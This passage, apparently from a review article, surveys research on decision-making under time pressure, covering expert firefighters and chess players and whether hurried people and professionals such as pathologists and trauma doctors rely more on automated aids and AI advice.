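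After less than an hour of practice, the 15-second limit no longer lowered the students' scores, at least on this task. In the first 20 problems, the limit cut their score from 0.63 to 0.33, on the same scale as in the simulation but measured by expected winnings. In the last 20, they scored 0.63 with the limit and 0.61 without it.

People don't always adapt well, however. *When time is money* (1996) examined choices in which delay had a cost but there was no fixed deadline. The lexicographic rule did very well in the simulations. In the experiments, people generally adjusted in sensible ways but sometimes failed to adapt. Fighting a slowly spreading fire or treating a deteriorating patient is more like these choices than like deciding within a 15-second countdown.

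### Recognising a situation instead of comparing options

If an hour of practice helps students, decades of practice might let experts avoid the trade-off almost entirely. The psychologist Gary Klein developed an influential account of how. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which an officer could have chosen differently. The officers reported taking less than a minute at 85% of these points, and Klein and colleagues found that they had compared options side by side at fewer than 12%.

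The recognition-primed decision model came from these interviews. In this model, an expert recognises a situation as a familiar type, so she knows which cues matter, what to expect next and what people usually do. She imagines carrying out the usual action, and if it would work, she does it. If it would nearly work, she adjusts it, and if it would fail, she imagines the next action that comes to mind.

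One officer had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging from the supports of a road sign. The standard harness attached from the front, but she was face down, and he imagined that turning her over would endanger both her and his crew. He then considered a second kind of strap, but it had the same problem. In less than a minute, he had rejected both, thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which could be fastened from behind, and ordered his crew to use it.

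The belt was made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, so the woman slipped through it. Luckily, another crew caught her from a ladder below. The officer realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. An expert who takes the first option that seems to work saves time but may never think of a better one.

Recognition can also warn experts that they have misunderstood a situation. Another officer was spraying water on what looked like the source of a house fire, but the water had little effect, and the house was strangely hot and quiet. He ordered his crew out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed within a minute. The main fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the fire wasn't behaving like the fires he knew.

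The interviews show how experienced officers remember making decisions, which is weaker evidence of how they made them. Eleven of the incidents had happened at least three years earlier, and an officer who compares two options in a few seconds may not remember doing so. The officers often could not name an alternative, so the interviewers sometimes suggested one. No one formally checked whether different researchers would classify the same decision the same way. Klein and colleagues did not set out to judge whether the decisions were correct, so the study cannot show how much deciding quickly worsened them.

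### Fast and slow chess

Chess is a better test of decision quality because the same people play at different speeds and a computer can score their moves. If experts choose moves mainly by recognising good ones, a shorter time limit should make their play only slightly worse.

Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988) tested whether experts suffer less from time pressure by having three chess masters and three weaker club players play both blitz games and slower games allowing 90 minutes for 40 moves. The weaker players' moves got worse in blitz, while the masters' seemed not to. But the study had only six players, and a chess expert rated their moves by judgement. Vidulich and Tsang (2026) point out in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* that his ratings did not separate the masters from the weaker players even in the slow games, although the masters should have won nearly all of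 them. The ratings could therefore easily have missed any harm that blitz did to the masters' play.

Two other findings that seemed to support recognition are also less convincing than they first appeared. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, by Gobet and Simon (1996), reports that the chess grandmaster Garry Kasparov performed only slightly worse when he played several strong opponents at once. His performance fell from a rating of 2750 to 2646. Under the standard rating formula, a player is expected to score about 65% against an opponent rated 104 points lower. Critics calculated that the drop would have taken Kasparov from first in the world to about 60th.

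Burns found in 2004 that chess players' rankings in blitz tournaments closely matched their rankings based on slower games. This shows that skill matters at high speed, but not how much worse each player performs, because the best players can still finish first if everyone plays worse.

Vidulich and Tsang measured the loss directly by comparing 20 grandmasters' blitz games with their slower games against the same opponents. The players had an average of about 7.5 seconds per move in blitz and three minutes in the slower games. A computer counted any move worse than its own choice as a blunder and measured the size in pawns:

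| | Slower games | Blitz |
|---|---|---|
| Share of moves that were blunders | 20% | 27% |
| Average size of a blunder, in pawns | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| Average loss per move, in pawns | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Eighteen of the 20 players lost more per move in blitz. Vidulich and Tsang also examined 11 world championship matches, in which players had to complete 40 moves in 150 minutes. Blunders increased as the 40th move approached and dropped afterward, when players had more time. This is consistent with the blitz result, but the comparison isolates the effect of time pressure less well because positions also change during a game.

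However, a large 2016 study found that time pressure made essentially no difference to error rates until players had less than 10 seconds for a move, according to Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* The difficulty of the position mattered much more than time or skill. The findings may differ because players choose how long to think. They spend little time on easy moves, so quick moves can look accurate even if hurrying harms the hard ones. In the championship games, quick moves generally contained fewer blunders than slow ones, but this reversed just before the time limit.

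In a 2012 experiment by Moxley and colleagues, chess players named the first move that came to mind, then had up to five minutes to choose a move. The stronger players kept their first move 73% of the time in easy positions but only 22% of the time in difficult ones, where their final moves were better than their first. Both stronger and weaker players benefited from the extra time.

Time limits do harm experts' decisions, at least in chess. It is less clear whether they harm experts less than novices. Vidulich and Tsang studied only elite players, and the one small experiment that compared masters with weaker players in fast and slow games used a doubtful measure. Experts still make better decisions than novices in the same short time, but this doesn't mean that hurrying harms their decisions less.

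The chess results count against the idea that expertise is mostly recognition, but they don't refute Klein's model, in which experts also imagine what an action would lead to. Imagining this takes time, especially in unfamiliar cases. Bossard, Kérivel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Decision-Making in Sport*, describe a version of the model in which experts who don't recognise a situation first have to diagnose it. Hurrying may also do less harm in other work than in chess, where a slightly inferior move can lose a game between grandmasters. A fire officer often needs only a plan that works, and looking for a better one gives the fire time to grow.

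Experts outside chess also seem to save their thinking for the hard parts. Moulton and colleagues observed in 2010 that surgeons slowed down when an operation became difficult or something unexpected happened, sometimes turning off the music or asking colleagues to stop talking. A tight deadline can prevent surgeons from slowing down at these moments.

Some deliberation may take very little time. In 2015, Cohen-Hatton and Honey trained fire commanders to consider their goals, the likely consequences and the balance of risks and benefits before acting. The commanders became more likely to form a plan first and took no longer to respond to unexpected events.

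## Does time pressure make people follow automated aids more?

A hurried person can save time by accepting an automated aid's answer. Experimenters have tested whether deadlines make people do this more often. In most of these experiments, a person inspects a picture, gets a yes-or-no answer from an aid, and makes the final decision. Some experimenters found that people followed the aid more under time pressure, while others found no change. Whether following the aid more improves decisions depends mainly on how reliable it is.

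### Comparing faces in two seconds

Border agencies use face recognition systems to check travellers against their passport photographs, sometimes with an officer who can overrule the system. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested how time pressure affects this arrangement, using 129 adults in the United States instead of officers. Each participant judged whether the two photographs in each of 78 pairs showed the same person.

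The faces stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, but participants could think about their answer for as long as they liked. People usually take 5 or 6 seconds over such a judgement without a time limit, so only the 2-second limit was clearly tight. After the faces disappeared, participants gave an answer, saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, and could then change their own. Hua and colleagues told them, truthfully, that the system would be right on 92.3% of pairs.

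| Viewing time | Correct before advice | Correct after advice | Pairs on which people switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

(The figures for accuracy before advice follow from the averages that Hua and colleagues published.)

The advice helped most after the shortest viewing time. People were 4.8 percentage points less accurate after 2 seconds of viewing than after 10, but the gap shrank to 2.2 points once they saw the advice.

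People also switched more often after 2 seconds than after 10. This can happen even if they are no more willing to follow the system, because people who make more mistakes disagree more often with an accurate aid and so have more occasions to switch. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that participants disagreed with the system on about 36% of pairs after 2 seconds and 33% after 10, and switched in about 49% and 45% of those disagreements. So about half of the extra switching probably came from more disagreements, and the rest from people being slightly more willing to switch when they disagreed.

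Hua and colleagues had also expected hurried people to accept more of the system's mistakes. On the face pairs the system got wrong, seeing its answer reduced people's accuracy by 44% of its initial level when they had 2 seconds to view the faces, 45% when they had 5 and 31% when they had 10. These drops did not differ statistically significantly, but the system made only two mistakes at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. An earlier experiment by the same team, with easier faces, showed a similar overall pattern but no statistically significant effects. The researchers think its participants were already too accurate for the advice to help much.

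### When following the aid more often helps

The same change in behaviour can help with one aid and harm with another, as a simple example shows. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time and an aid is right 90% of the time, with two possible answers and independent errors. In 100 cases, both are right in 72 and both are wrong in 2. They disagree in the other 26, where the aid is right in 18 and the person in 8.

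If she can't tell which disagreements the aid gets right and follows it in half of them, she gets 72 + 9 + 4 = 85 answers correct. If she follows it in 80% of them, she gets about 88.

Now suppose the aid is right only 60% of the time. Both are right in 48 cases, the aid alone in 12 and the person alone in 32. Following the aid in half of the disagreements gives 70 correct answers, and following it in 80% gives 64. A general formula covers both aids:

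final accuracy = p + f · (a − p)

Here p is the person's accuracy, a is the aid's accuracy, and f is the share of disagreements in which she follows the aid. Following the aid more often helps when a is larger than p and harms when a is smaller. The formula assumes only that she is as likely to follow the aid when it is wrong as when it is right; their errors don't have to be independent.

A real deadline would also lower the person's own accuracy, so the table includes a case where hurrying reduces it from 80% to 70%.

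| Person's own accuracy | Follows the aid in | Result with a 90% aid | Result with a 60% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (unhurried) | 50% of disagreements | 85% | 70% |
| 80% (unhurried) | 80% of disagreements | 88% | 64% |
| 70% (hurried) | 50% of disagreements | 80% | 65% |
| 70% (hurried) | 80% of disagreements | 86% | 62% |

Suppose someone follows the aid half the time when unhurried and 80% of the time when hurried. With the 90% aid, hurrying raises her score from 85% to 86%. An experimenter who looked only at her final answers might conclude that the deadline had done no harm, although her own judgement had become much worse. With the 60% aid, hurrying lowers her score from 70% to 62%. Five of those eight points come from her worse judgement, because her score would have fallen to 65% even if she had followed the aid no more than before.

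### Searching for targets from a drone

*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) reported that hurried people depended on an automated aid more than people who had longer to evaluate its recommendations. In a simulated task, participants looked for targets from a drone while the aid told them whether a target was present. The experimenters varied the aid's reliability and the time available. Time pressure improved the combined performance of person and aid when the aid was highly reliable, and made it worse when the aid was unreliable.

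The result with the reliable aid is more surprising, because hurrying normally makes people less accurate. Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, describe how this happened in a related 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller. People under time pressure tended to comply with a highly reliable aid and did as well as the aid or better, while those with enough time tended to ignore it and were less accurate than the aid alone.

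People can also keep complying with an aid after the time pressure ends. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students at New Mexico State University did a simulated target-detection task in two sessions, with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Some were hurried in both sessions, some in neither, and some in only one. Students hurried in the first session did just as well in the second whether or not they were hurried again. They kept complying with the aid even when they had more time to overrule it.

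This suggests that a deadline can make people follow an aid more, and that the effect can last. Hurried students had apparently learned that complying worked, and they kept doing it. That habit is useful with a 95% reliable aid, but it could do harm if the aid later became less reliable, for example because a sensor began to fail, and the person kept complying.

Tunstall and Rice then varied both the time available and how hard the targets were to find. They found that complying with the aid under time pressure helped less when the targets were easy. One possible reason is that following the aid adds little accuracy when people already do well without it. By the formula, if a person is right in 94% of easy cases without help and the aid is right in 95%, following it in 80% of disagreements instead of 50% raises accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. If the person is right in 70% of hard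 cases, the same change adds 7.5 points.

Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure could help overcome people's reluctance to use very reliable aids. But in the worked example, hurrying the person so that she follows the 90% aid more often raises accuracy by only 1 point, while getting her to follow it more often without hurrying her raises it by 3. Hurrying also makes her less able to notice when the aid is wrong.

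### Replanning a missile strike

Planning takes many linked decisions, rather than the single yes-or-no answer needed to detect a target. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, asked people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to assign cruise missiles to missions. Each missile needed the right warhead and navigation equipment for its mission. There were too few missiles for every mission, so planners also had to consider which missions mattered most. They could match them by hand or ask the computer for a plan, which always met the fixed requirements but was usually not the best available.

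Each person planned two strikes, and the best performer would receive a $60 gift certificate. In the easier scenario, they had five minutes, which pilot tests had shown to be comfortable. The harder scenario began in the same way, but after three and a half minutes new orders reversed the missions' order of priority. Participants then had a minute and a half to revise the plan.

The researchers analysed data from 16 people and sorted them by whether they had called the automation never, once, or at least twice. The odds of falling into a higher category were twice as high in the harder scenario as in the easier one (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Doubled odds would raise a 50% chance of using the automation at least once to about 67%. They don't mean that people called it twice as often.

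Boussemart and colleagues interpret this as greater reliance under time pressure, but the new orders also required a second plan. Someone who always asked the computer for one draft per plan would have used it once in the easier scenario and twice in the harder one, without relying on it more for each plan. A scenario that also reversed the priorities but left plenty of time would have separated the two explanations better.

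Despite the extra calls, overall plan scores did not differ reliably between the scenarios. The scores combined how many missions had missiles with how well the missiles suited them. Boussemart and colleagues suggest that the deadline may have been too mild to harm performance, or that the automation may have made up for the harm. The experiment can't show which, because people could use the automation in both scenarios. With only 16 participants, it could also have missed a moderate difference.

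Participants' comments afterwards are more informative about why people use or avoid an aid in a hurry. Several realised they should have used the automation after the new orders arrived, but said they had been under too much pressure to think straight. Others refused to use it because they thought they could do better by hand, and most of these said learning how it worked wasn't worth the effort. The researchers observed informally that people who tried to find the best plan by hand suffered most from the change in orders.

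The highest scorer in the harder scenario instead let the automation produce a new plan, accepted that it was good enough, and then improved it by changing the assignment of two missiles. One success can't show that this method is generally better, but it is a sensible way to use a minute and a half, because the computer does the long matching task and the planner can spend his time on a small part that he can improve.

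### Screening luggage

Experiments on luggage screening give less support to the idea that people rely more on an aid under time pressure. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images. One group had 5 seconds per image and the other 10. Each person judged 120 images alone and 120 with an aid that was right 85% of the time and gave its answer before the image appeared.

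The researchers also recorded how much of each image people searched. Participants saw the whole bag briefly, then had to move the mouse to uncover a small area at a time.

People were right 83.7% of the time with a 5-second limit and 90.4% with a 10-second limit. The aid lowered accuracy slightly, from 88.3% to 86.3%, and the shorter limit reduced accuracy about as much with the aid as without it. The shorter limit also didn't change how the aid affected how long or how widely people searched. Rieger and colleagues found no evidence of greater dependence on the aid under time pressure.

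They describe this restraint as sensible, because people were generally more accurate without the aid. That is convincing for the group with 10 seconds, but less so for the group with 5. On an index of sensitivity similar to d′, the aid alone scored 2.59. People scored 2.81 with 10 seconds and 1.96 with 5, averaged over trials with and without the aid. So the hurried group was worse than the aid at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones, and might have done better by using its answers more. The difference in plain accuracy was small, 83.7% against 85%, because the aid raised many false alarms.

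Because of those false alarms, the aid was much more reliable when it declared a bag safe than when it warned of a weapon. In each set of 60 images, 30 of which contained a weapon, it missed one weapon and raised eight false alarms. It was therefore right in 22 of its 23 "safe" answers but only 29 of its 37 warnings. Participants seem to have made some use of this, since they stopped searching earlier with the aid than without it when there was no weapon.

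Following an aid is only one way to save time, and the hurried group seems to have used another by relying more on where they had seen weapons before. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons appeared in the same quarter of the image. With 5 seconds, people were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when a weapon was in that quarter than when it was elsewhere. With 10 seconds, there was no difference.

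Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared two ways of presenting an automated aid's advice in two luggage-screening experiments. People had 4.5 seconds for some images and 9 for others. They worked alone, with a highly reliable aid, or with a less reliable one. In one experiment, people saw the aid's answer before inspecting the bag. In the other, they inspected the bag first, then saw the aid's answer and made a final decision.

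The shorter time limit lowered performance with or without an aid when the advice came first, but only for people working alone when the advice came afterwards. Time pressure never improved overall performance, even with the highly reliable aid, so these experiments did not reproduce the benefit that Rice and colleagues reported. People using the aid also mostly did worse than the aid alone.

Rieger and Manzey got a more favourable result in two later experiments, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (2024). People searched for target letters in a simulated medical image, which they again had to uncover with the mouse. Time pressure lowered their sensitivity when they worked alone but not when they had a highly reliable aid. This held whether the time limit changed from image to image or stayed the same for a whole block. But people with the aid always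 had lower sensitivity than the aid by itself.

### Why the experiments disagree

The answer probably depends partly on how much time checking takes. Suppose a check takes 5 seconds and always reveals whether the aid is wrong. Someone using a 95% reliable aid then spends an average of 100 seconds checking for each mistake she catches, because only one answer in 20 is wrong. The average is about 33 seconds with an 85% reliable aid and 12.5 seconds with a 60% reliable aid. Under a deadline, she has to take this time from the rest of her work, so she has the most reason to stop checking when the aid is very reliable.

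This fits the experiment in which students kept complying with a 95% reliable aid, and it fits the luggage experiment in which people did not depend more on an 85% reliable one. It also helps explain why difficulty matters. A person can check for an obvious target at a glance, so even a short deadline leaves her time to do it. A hidden target takes longer to rule out, and that makes accepting the aid's answer more attractive. (An aid that shows its reasoning might be quicker to check, a possibility that Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, tested with people managing uncrewed vehicles.)

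Using an aid also takes time and effort, as Lee and See pointed out, and people who are short of time may be unwilling to spend them. The aids for faces and luggage gave their answers automatically, so people had nothing to set up, but the missile planners had to start the automation and understand its output. Someone who learned to use the missile-planning aid on a quiet day would have found it much easier to use when the orders changed.

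*Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) offers a competing explanation, that hurried people have less mental capacity left for deciding whether to trust an aid, so they go with their first impression. The two explanations predict different responses to an aid that is often wrong. If people weigh whether checking is worth the time and effort, they should keep checking such an aid even when hurried. If they have stopped considering whether to trust it, they may follow even a bad aid more.

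In the drone experiment by Rice and colleagues, time pressure lowered performance with the unreliable aid. This seems to support the second prediction, but as the worked example shows, hurrying would lower performance with such an aid even if people followed it no more than before. An experimenter would need to count how often people followed the unreliable aid when they disagreed with it to tell the two explanations apart.

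The order of the advice may matter because it affects how much people's own judgement adds. If the aid's advice comes first, people may look less carefully at a bag it has marked safe, so their own answer adds less. If they answer first, they make a separate judgement, and the advice can then correct a hasty mistake. People answered first in the face-matching experiment, and there, too, the advice narrowed the gap between hurried and unhurried people. However, Rieger and Manzey compared the two orders across separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments could have contributed to the results. Deciding twice also takes extra time, which a nurse or an air traffic controller may not have.

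The deadlines also differed in how tight they were. In the 2021 luggage experiment, people given 10 seconds took on average about 3.1 seconds to correctly report a weapon and 6.5 seconds to correctly declare a bag safe. A 5-second limit therefore left most people enough time to find a weapon and mainly cut short their search of harmless bags. Rieger and colleagues note that the earlier experiments by Rice's group used much tighter limits, which may have left people little choice but to rely on the aid. Some experimenters avoid this problem by basing each person's limit on how long they take when unhurried.

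Finally, researchers have used "reliance" for several kinds of behaviour, and these don't always change together. They can also change when a person's attitude to the aid hasn't. A person who is right 80% of the time will agree with an aid that is right 90% of the time in 74% of cases, even if she never looks at its answers. If hurrying lowers her accuracy to 70%, she will agree with it in only 66%, so an experimenter who measured agreement might conclude that she relied on it less. If she does look at the aid's answers, and gives way in half of all disagreements whether hurried or not, she will switch in 13% of cases when unhurried and 17% when hurried. An experimenter who counted switches might therefore conclude that she relied on it more.

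People under time pressure search less even when they have no aid, so less searching doesn't by itself show that they rely on an aid more. In the 2024 letter-search experiments, people searched less under time pressure and also when they had an aid, and Rieger and Manzey take this as a sign that they followed the aid without thoroughly checking it. To show that a deadline increases reliance, researchers would have to find that the aid reduces searching by more when time is short than when it isn't. In the 2021 luggage experiment, the aid did not have this larger effect under time pressure.

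People can also search less and still overrule the aid. In the letter-search experiments, their sensitivity was always lower than the aid's. It would have matched the aid's if they had accepted every answer, so they must have rejected some of the aid's correct answers after checking less of the image.

### Why people with an aid do worse than the aid alone

This shortfall appears in many experiments, with and without a deadline. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* also reports that people often use decision aids less well than they could. In the face-matching experiment, participants knew the system was right 92.3% of the time and could have matched that score by copying its answers, but they scored less than 80% at every viewing time.

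The worked example shows how hard it is for a person to improve on a good aid. If the person is right 80% of the time and the aid 90%, then out of every 100 cases, there are 18 where only the aid is right and 8 where only the person is. She does better than the aid only if she correctly overrules it more often than she wrongly overrules it. If she correctly overrules it in 4 of the 8 cases, she can wrongly overrule it in at most 3 of the 18.

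A deadline makes this harder. If hurrying lowers her accuracy to 70%, only the aid is right in 27 cases and only she is right in 7. She then has more chances to change a correct answer to a wrong one and fewer to correct a wrong one, with less time to tell them apart.

Copying a good aid every time would therefore raise the average score in many of these experiments. It would also stop the person from catching the aid's mistakes, which is often why an organisation wants a person there. The value of catching those mistakes depends on how serious they are. An unnecessary bag search and a missed gun count equally in average accuracy, although the missed gun is worse for an airport.

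## Do hurried professionals lean more on AI advice?

Most people in those experiments were students or members of the public doing a task they had just learned. Professionals know their work far better, so they may need less help and be readier to reject a machine's answer. Only a few researchers have given professionals both a deadline and AI advice. In the most direct test, the professionals relied on the advice slightly more when hurried. Experiments with the public suggest that the effect of time pressure depends on whether people see the advice before or after they form their own view.

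### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach and colleagues published that test in March 2026. Of their 28 experts, 25 were pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI program's estimate on the screen. A 10-second countdown ran for half the images in each round. The program was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

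| | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct first judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Reliance here is the normalised weight of advice, where 0.5 means the final estimate is halfway between the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The countdown raised reliance by 0.06 (p = 0.017). A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.11, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate.

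Experience mattered at least as much as the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues sorted the experts into four bands, from under 5 years' experience to over 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up. At that rate, reliance would be 0.18 higher among the least experienced experts than among the most experienced, three times the effect of the countdown, although only two of the 28 experts had less than five years' experience.

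The extra reliance did not noticeably harm the experts' average accuracy. The countdown added 1.7 points to their error when they worked alone and 0.5 points when they had the AI. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that the advice protected them from the effects of hurrying.

Averages can hide serious individual mistakes. With or without the countdown, wrong advice moved a correct estimate to the wrong side of the 25% threshold for DNA sequencing in about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates. A 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues found a similar rate, 6 to 11%, in other medical specialties.

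This count leaves out some of the harm. If a sample contains 70% tumour cells and the AI's advice moves an expert's estimate from 70% to 40%, the change isn't counted because 40% is still above 25%. The 7% is also a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The rate must be higher among cases where a correct expert received wrong advice.

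In the overturned cases, the experts' estimates were further from the truth when a countdown was running. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. The evidence is thin because it compares 19 cases with 19 others, and the errors varied widely in both groups. If we treat the cases as independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large nearly one time in five.

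### Could the extra reliance be noise?

The normalised measure does not account for the direction in which an estimate moves, so it can rise when people become less consistent, even if they ignore the AI.

Suppose an expert first estimates 40, the AI says 60, and she ignores it. When she is unhurried, her second estimate differs from her first by 4 points, up or down. The formula gives 0.20 for an estimate of 44 and 0.14 for one of 36, an average of 0.17. When she is hurried, her estimates differ by 8 points. The formula gives 0.40 for an estimate of 48 and 0.22 for one of 32, an average of 0.31. Her measured reliance nearly doubles, although she never uses the advice. The plain weight of advice would average zero in both cases.

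The countdown made the experts less accurate when they worked alone, so their estimates probably varied more from one round to the next. That could explain some of the rise from 0.48 to 0.54.

Rosbach and colleagues also used a second method that does take direction into account, modelling each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. With the countdown, the weight on the expert's first estimate was 0.50 rather than 0.57, and the weight on the AI's was 0.48 rather than 0.41. This supports the idea that hurried experts used the AI more, but the researchers fitted separate models for the two conditions and did not test whether the weights differed reliably between them.

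Noise can affect these weights too. The expert and the AI are both estimating the same true percentage, so the AI's number would help predict her second estimate even if she never saw it. If hurrying makes her first estimate a worse guide to her second, the model will tend to give the AI's number more weight. A group of experts who did both rounds without AI would have shown how much of the weight arises this way.

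The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This is more encouraging, because the experts may have recognised some of the bad advice, but the same caution applies. An expert whose first estimate was far off will usually do better on a second attempt, which brings her closer to an accurate AI estimate whether or not she uses the advice.

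*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, an earlier paper by Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), seems to analyse the same experiment, since it describes the same design and number of experts. Experts aligned more closely with the AI when its estimate resembled their own wrong one, which the researchers treat as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. They expected time pressure to strengthen this tendency, but it appeared to weaken it. Hurried experts may have given the AI more weight whether or not it agreed with them.

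These findings all come from a small online study. Rosbach and colleagues recruited the experts through a professional network and showed them images without the patient's clinical background. The experts also saw explanations of the AI's estimate, which may have increased their trust in it. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the experts may have taken less care than they do at work.

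### Trauma doctors who decide before the advice arrives

In emergency medicine, the information that any AI advice is based on arrives piece by piece. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of AI support with 35 medical providers, nearly all of them doctors. Twenty worked in surgery, 10 in emergency medicine and 5 in critical care.

Each provider listened to spoken reports on 12 simulated patients, based on real cases of injured children. For each patient, they decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed neurosurgery. Each report lasted about 90 seconds, and providers then had 30 more seconds on a countdown clock.

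For some patients, the providers had no AI support. For others, a display collected the reported findings and highlighted the abnormal ones. For the rest, the same display also recommended for or against each treatment after the report ended. The researchers controlled the recommendations and made a quarter of them wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high when providers saw AI information and recommendations as when they had no AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Information alone produced no reliable improvement over no AI (odds ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.98), but it was not reliably worse than information with recommendations. Neither display changed how long providers took to decide.

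The experiment can show how trained people use AI advice when they have about two minutes per patient. It can't show whether hurrying made the providers rely on the AI more, because everyone worked against the clock. The time limit was also fairly generous, since they ran out of time in only 8 of 816 decisions.

It also raises doubts about how much of the improvement came from the recommendations themselves. The table shows how often the providers were right, grouped by when they chose their final answer.

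| AI support | Correct when chosen during the report | Correct when chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 55% |
| Information only | 55% | 65% |
| Information and recommendations | 64% | 68% |

The two AI displays were identical until the report ended. Among answers chosen during the report, providers did better in the condition where a recommendation was still to come (64% against 55%). The recommendation can't have improved these answers, because providers chose them before seeing it and never changed them. Part of the gap arises because providers who corrected a wrong answer after the recommendation are counted in the right-hand column instead. But only 16 answers changed from wrong to right, too few to explain most of the gap. The rest may be due to chance or differences between the cases.

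In a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation (134 of 408), the provider had already moved on to the next patient before it appeared. Where a provider did see it, we can ask whether she used it well. Two measures of appropriate reliance help here:

- **Accepting good advice:** when her first answer is wrong and the AI is right, how often does she switch to the right answer?
- **Resisting bad advice:** when her first answer is right and the AI is wrong, how often does she keep it?

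Someone who always follows the AI accepts 100% of its correct advice and rejects 0% of its wrong advice, while someone who always ignores it does the opposite. A person who can tell good advice from bad accepts most of the correct advice and rejects most of the wrong advice. If people under a deadline accepted more of both kinds, they would simply be following the AI more. If they accepted less of the correct advice and more of the wrong advice, they would have become worse at judging when to follow it.

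Mastrianni and colleagues published counts that allow a rough calculation. In 66 decisions, providers had given a wrong answer before seeing a correct recommendation, and they switched to the right answer in 15 (23%). In 31 decisions, they had given a right answer before seeing a wrong recommendation, and they kept it in 29 (94%). Under-reliance was therefore the more common failure, and the providers resisted bad advice very well mostly because they rarely changed their minds at all.

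Their comments fit this. Twelve said they had ignored the recommendations, some because they didn't know how the developers had trained the system. Others used the recommendations as a check, and one emergency physician found even a wrong one useful because it "forces me to stop and think".

Providers might follow the AI's advice more often in a real trauma room, because the online experiment lacked pressures they might face there. Several worried that overruling the AI could cause distrust within the team or lead to legal trouble. A surgical resident said they might be more afraid to go against it in real time.

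### Advice before or after a first answer

Earlier experiments with the public compared the two arrangements directly. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, 2024) asked people recruited online to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and rules linking symptoms to five medicines. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable but inferior one 0.5, and a wrong one 0.

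Some people saw the AI's recommendation along with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The AI chose the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so its average score was 0.70. Swaroop and colleagues defined over-reliance as the share of puzzles on which a person gave the same answer as the AI when that answer was not the best medicine.

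In the first experiment, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, alternating between blocks with and without a timer. The timer allowed 60 seconds per puzzle, although people could run over. When the advice came first, over-reliance was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

People who had worked against the timer kept working in much the same way after it disappeared, just as students in the earlier target-detection experiment kept the habits they had formed under time pressure. This weakened the comparison, so for their second experiment Swaroop and colleagues gave 316 new people either a timer throughout or no timer at all.

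| Support | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

Time pressure raised over-reliance by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008) when people saw the AI's advice before answering. When they answered first, it raised over-reliance by only 8 points, which Swaroop and colleagues describe as a marginal increase.

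The definition probably exaggerates over-reliance somewhat, because people can reach the AI's answer without copying it. An inferior medicine still fits the alien's symptoms, so a hurried person may find it on her own and stop looking for a better one. But people faced the same kinds of puzzle in both arrangements, and the rise was larger when the advice came first, so coincidence alone is unlikely to explain the rise.

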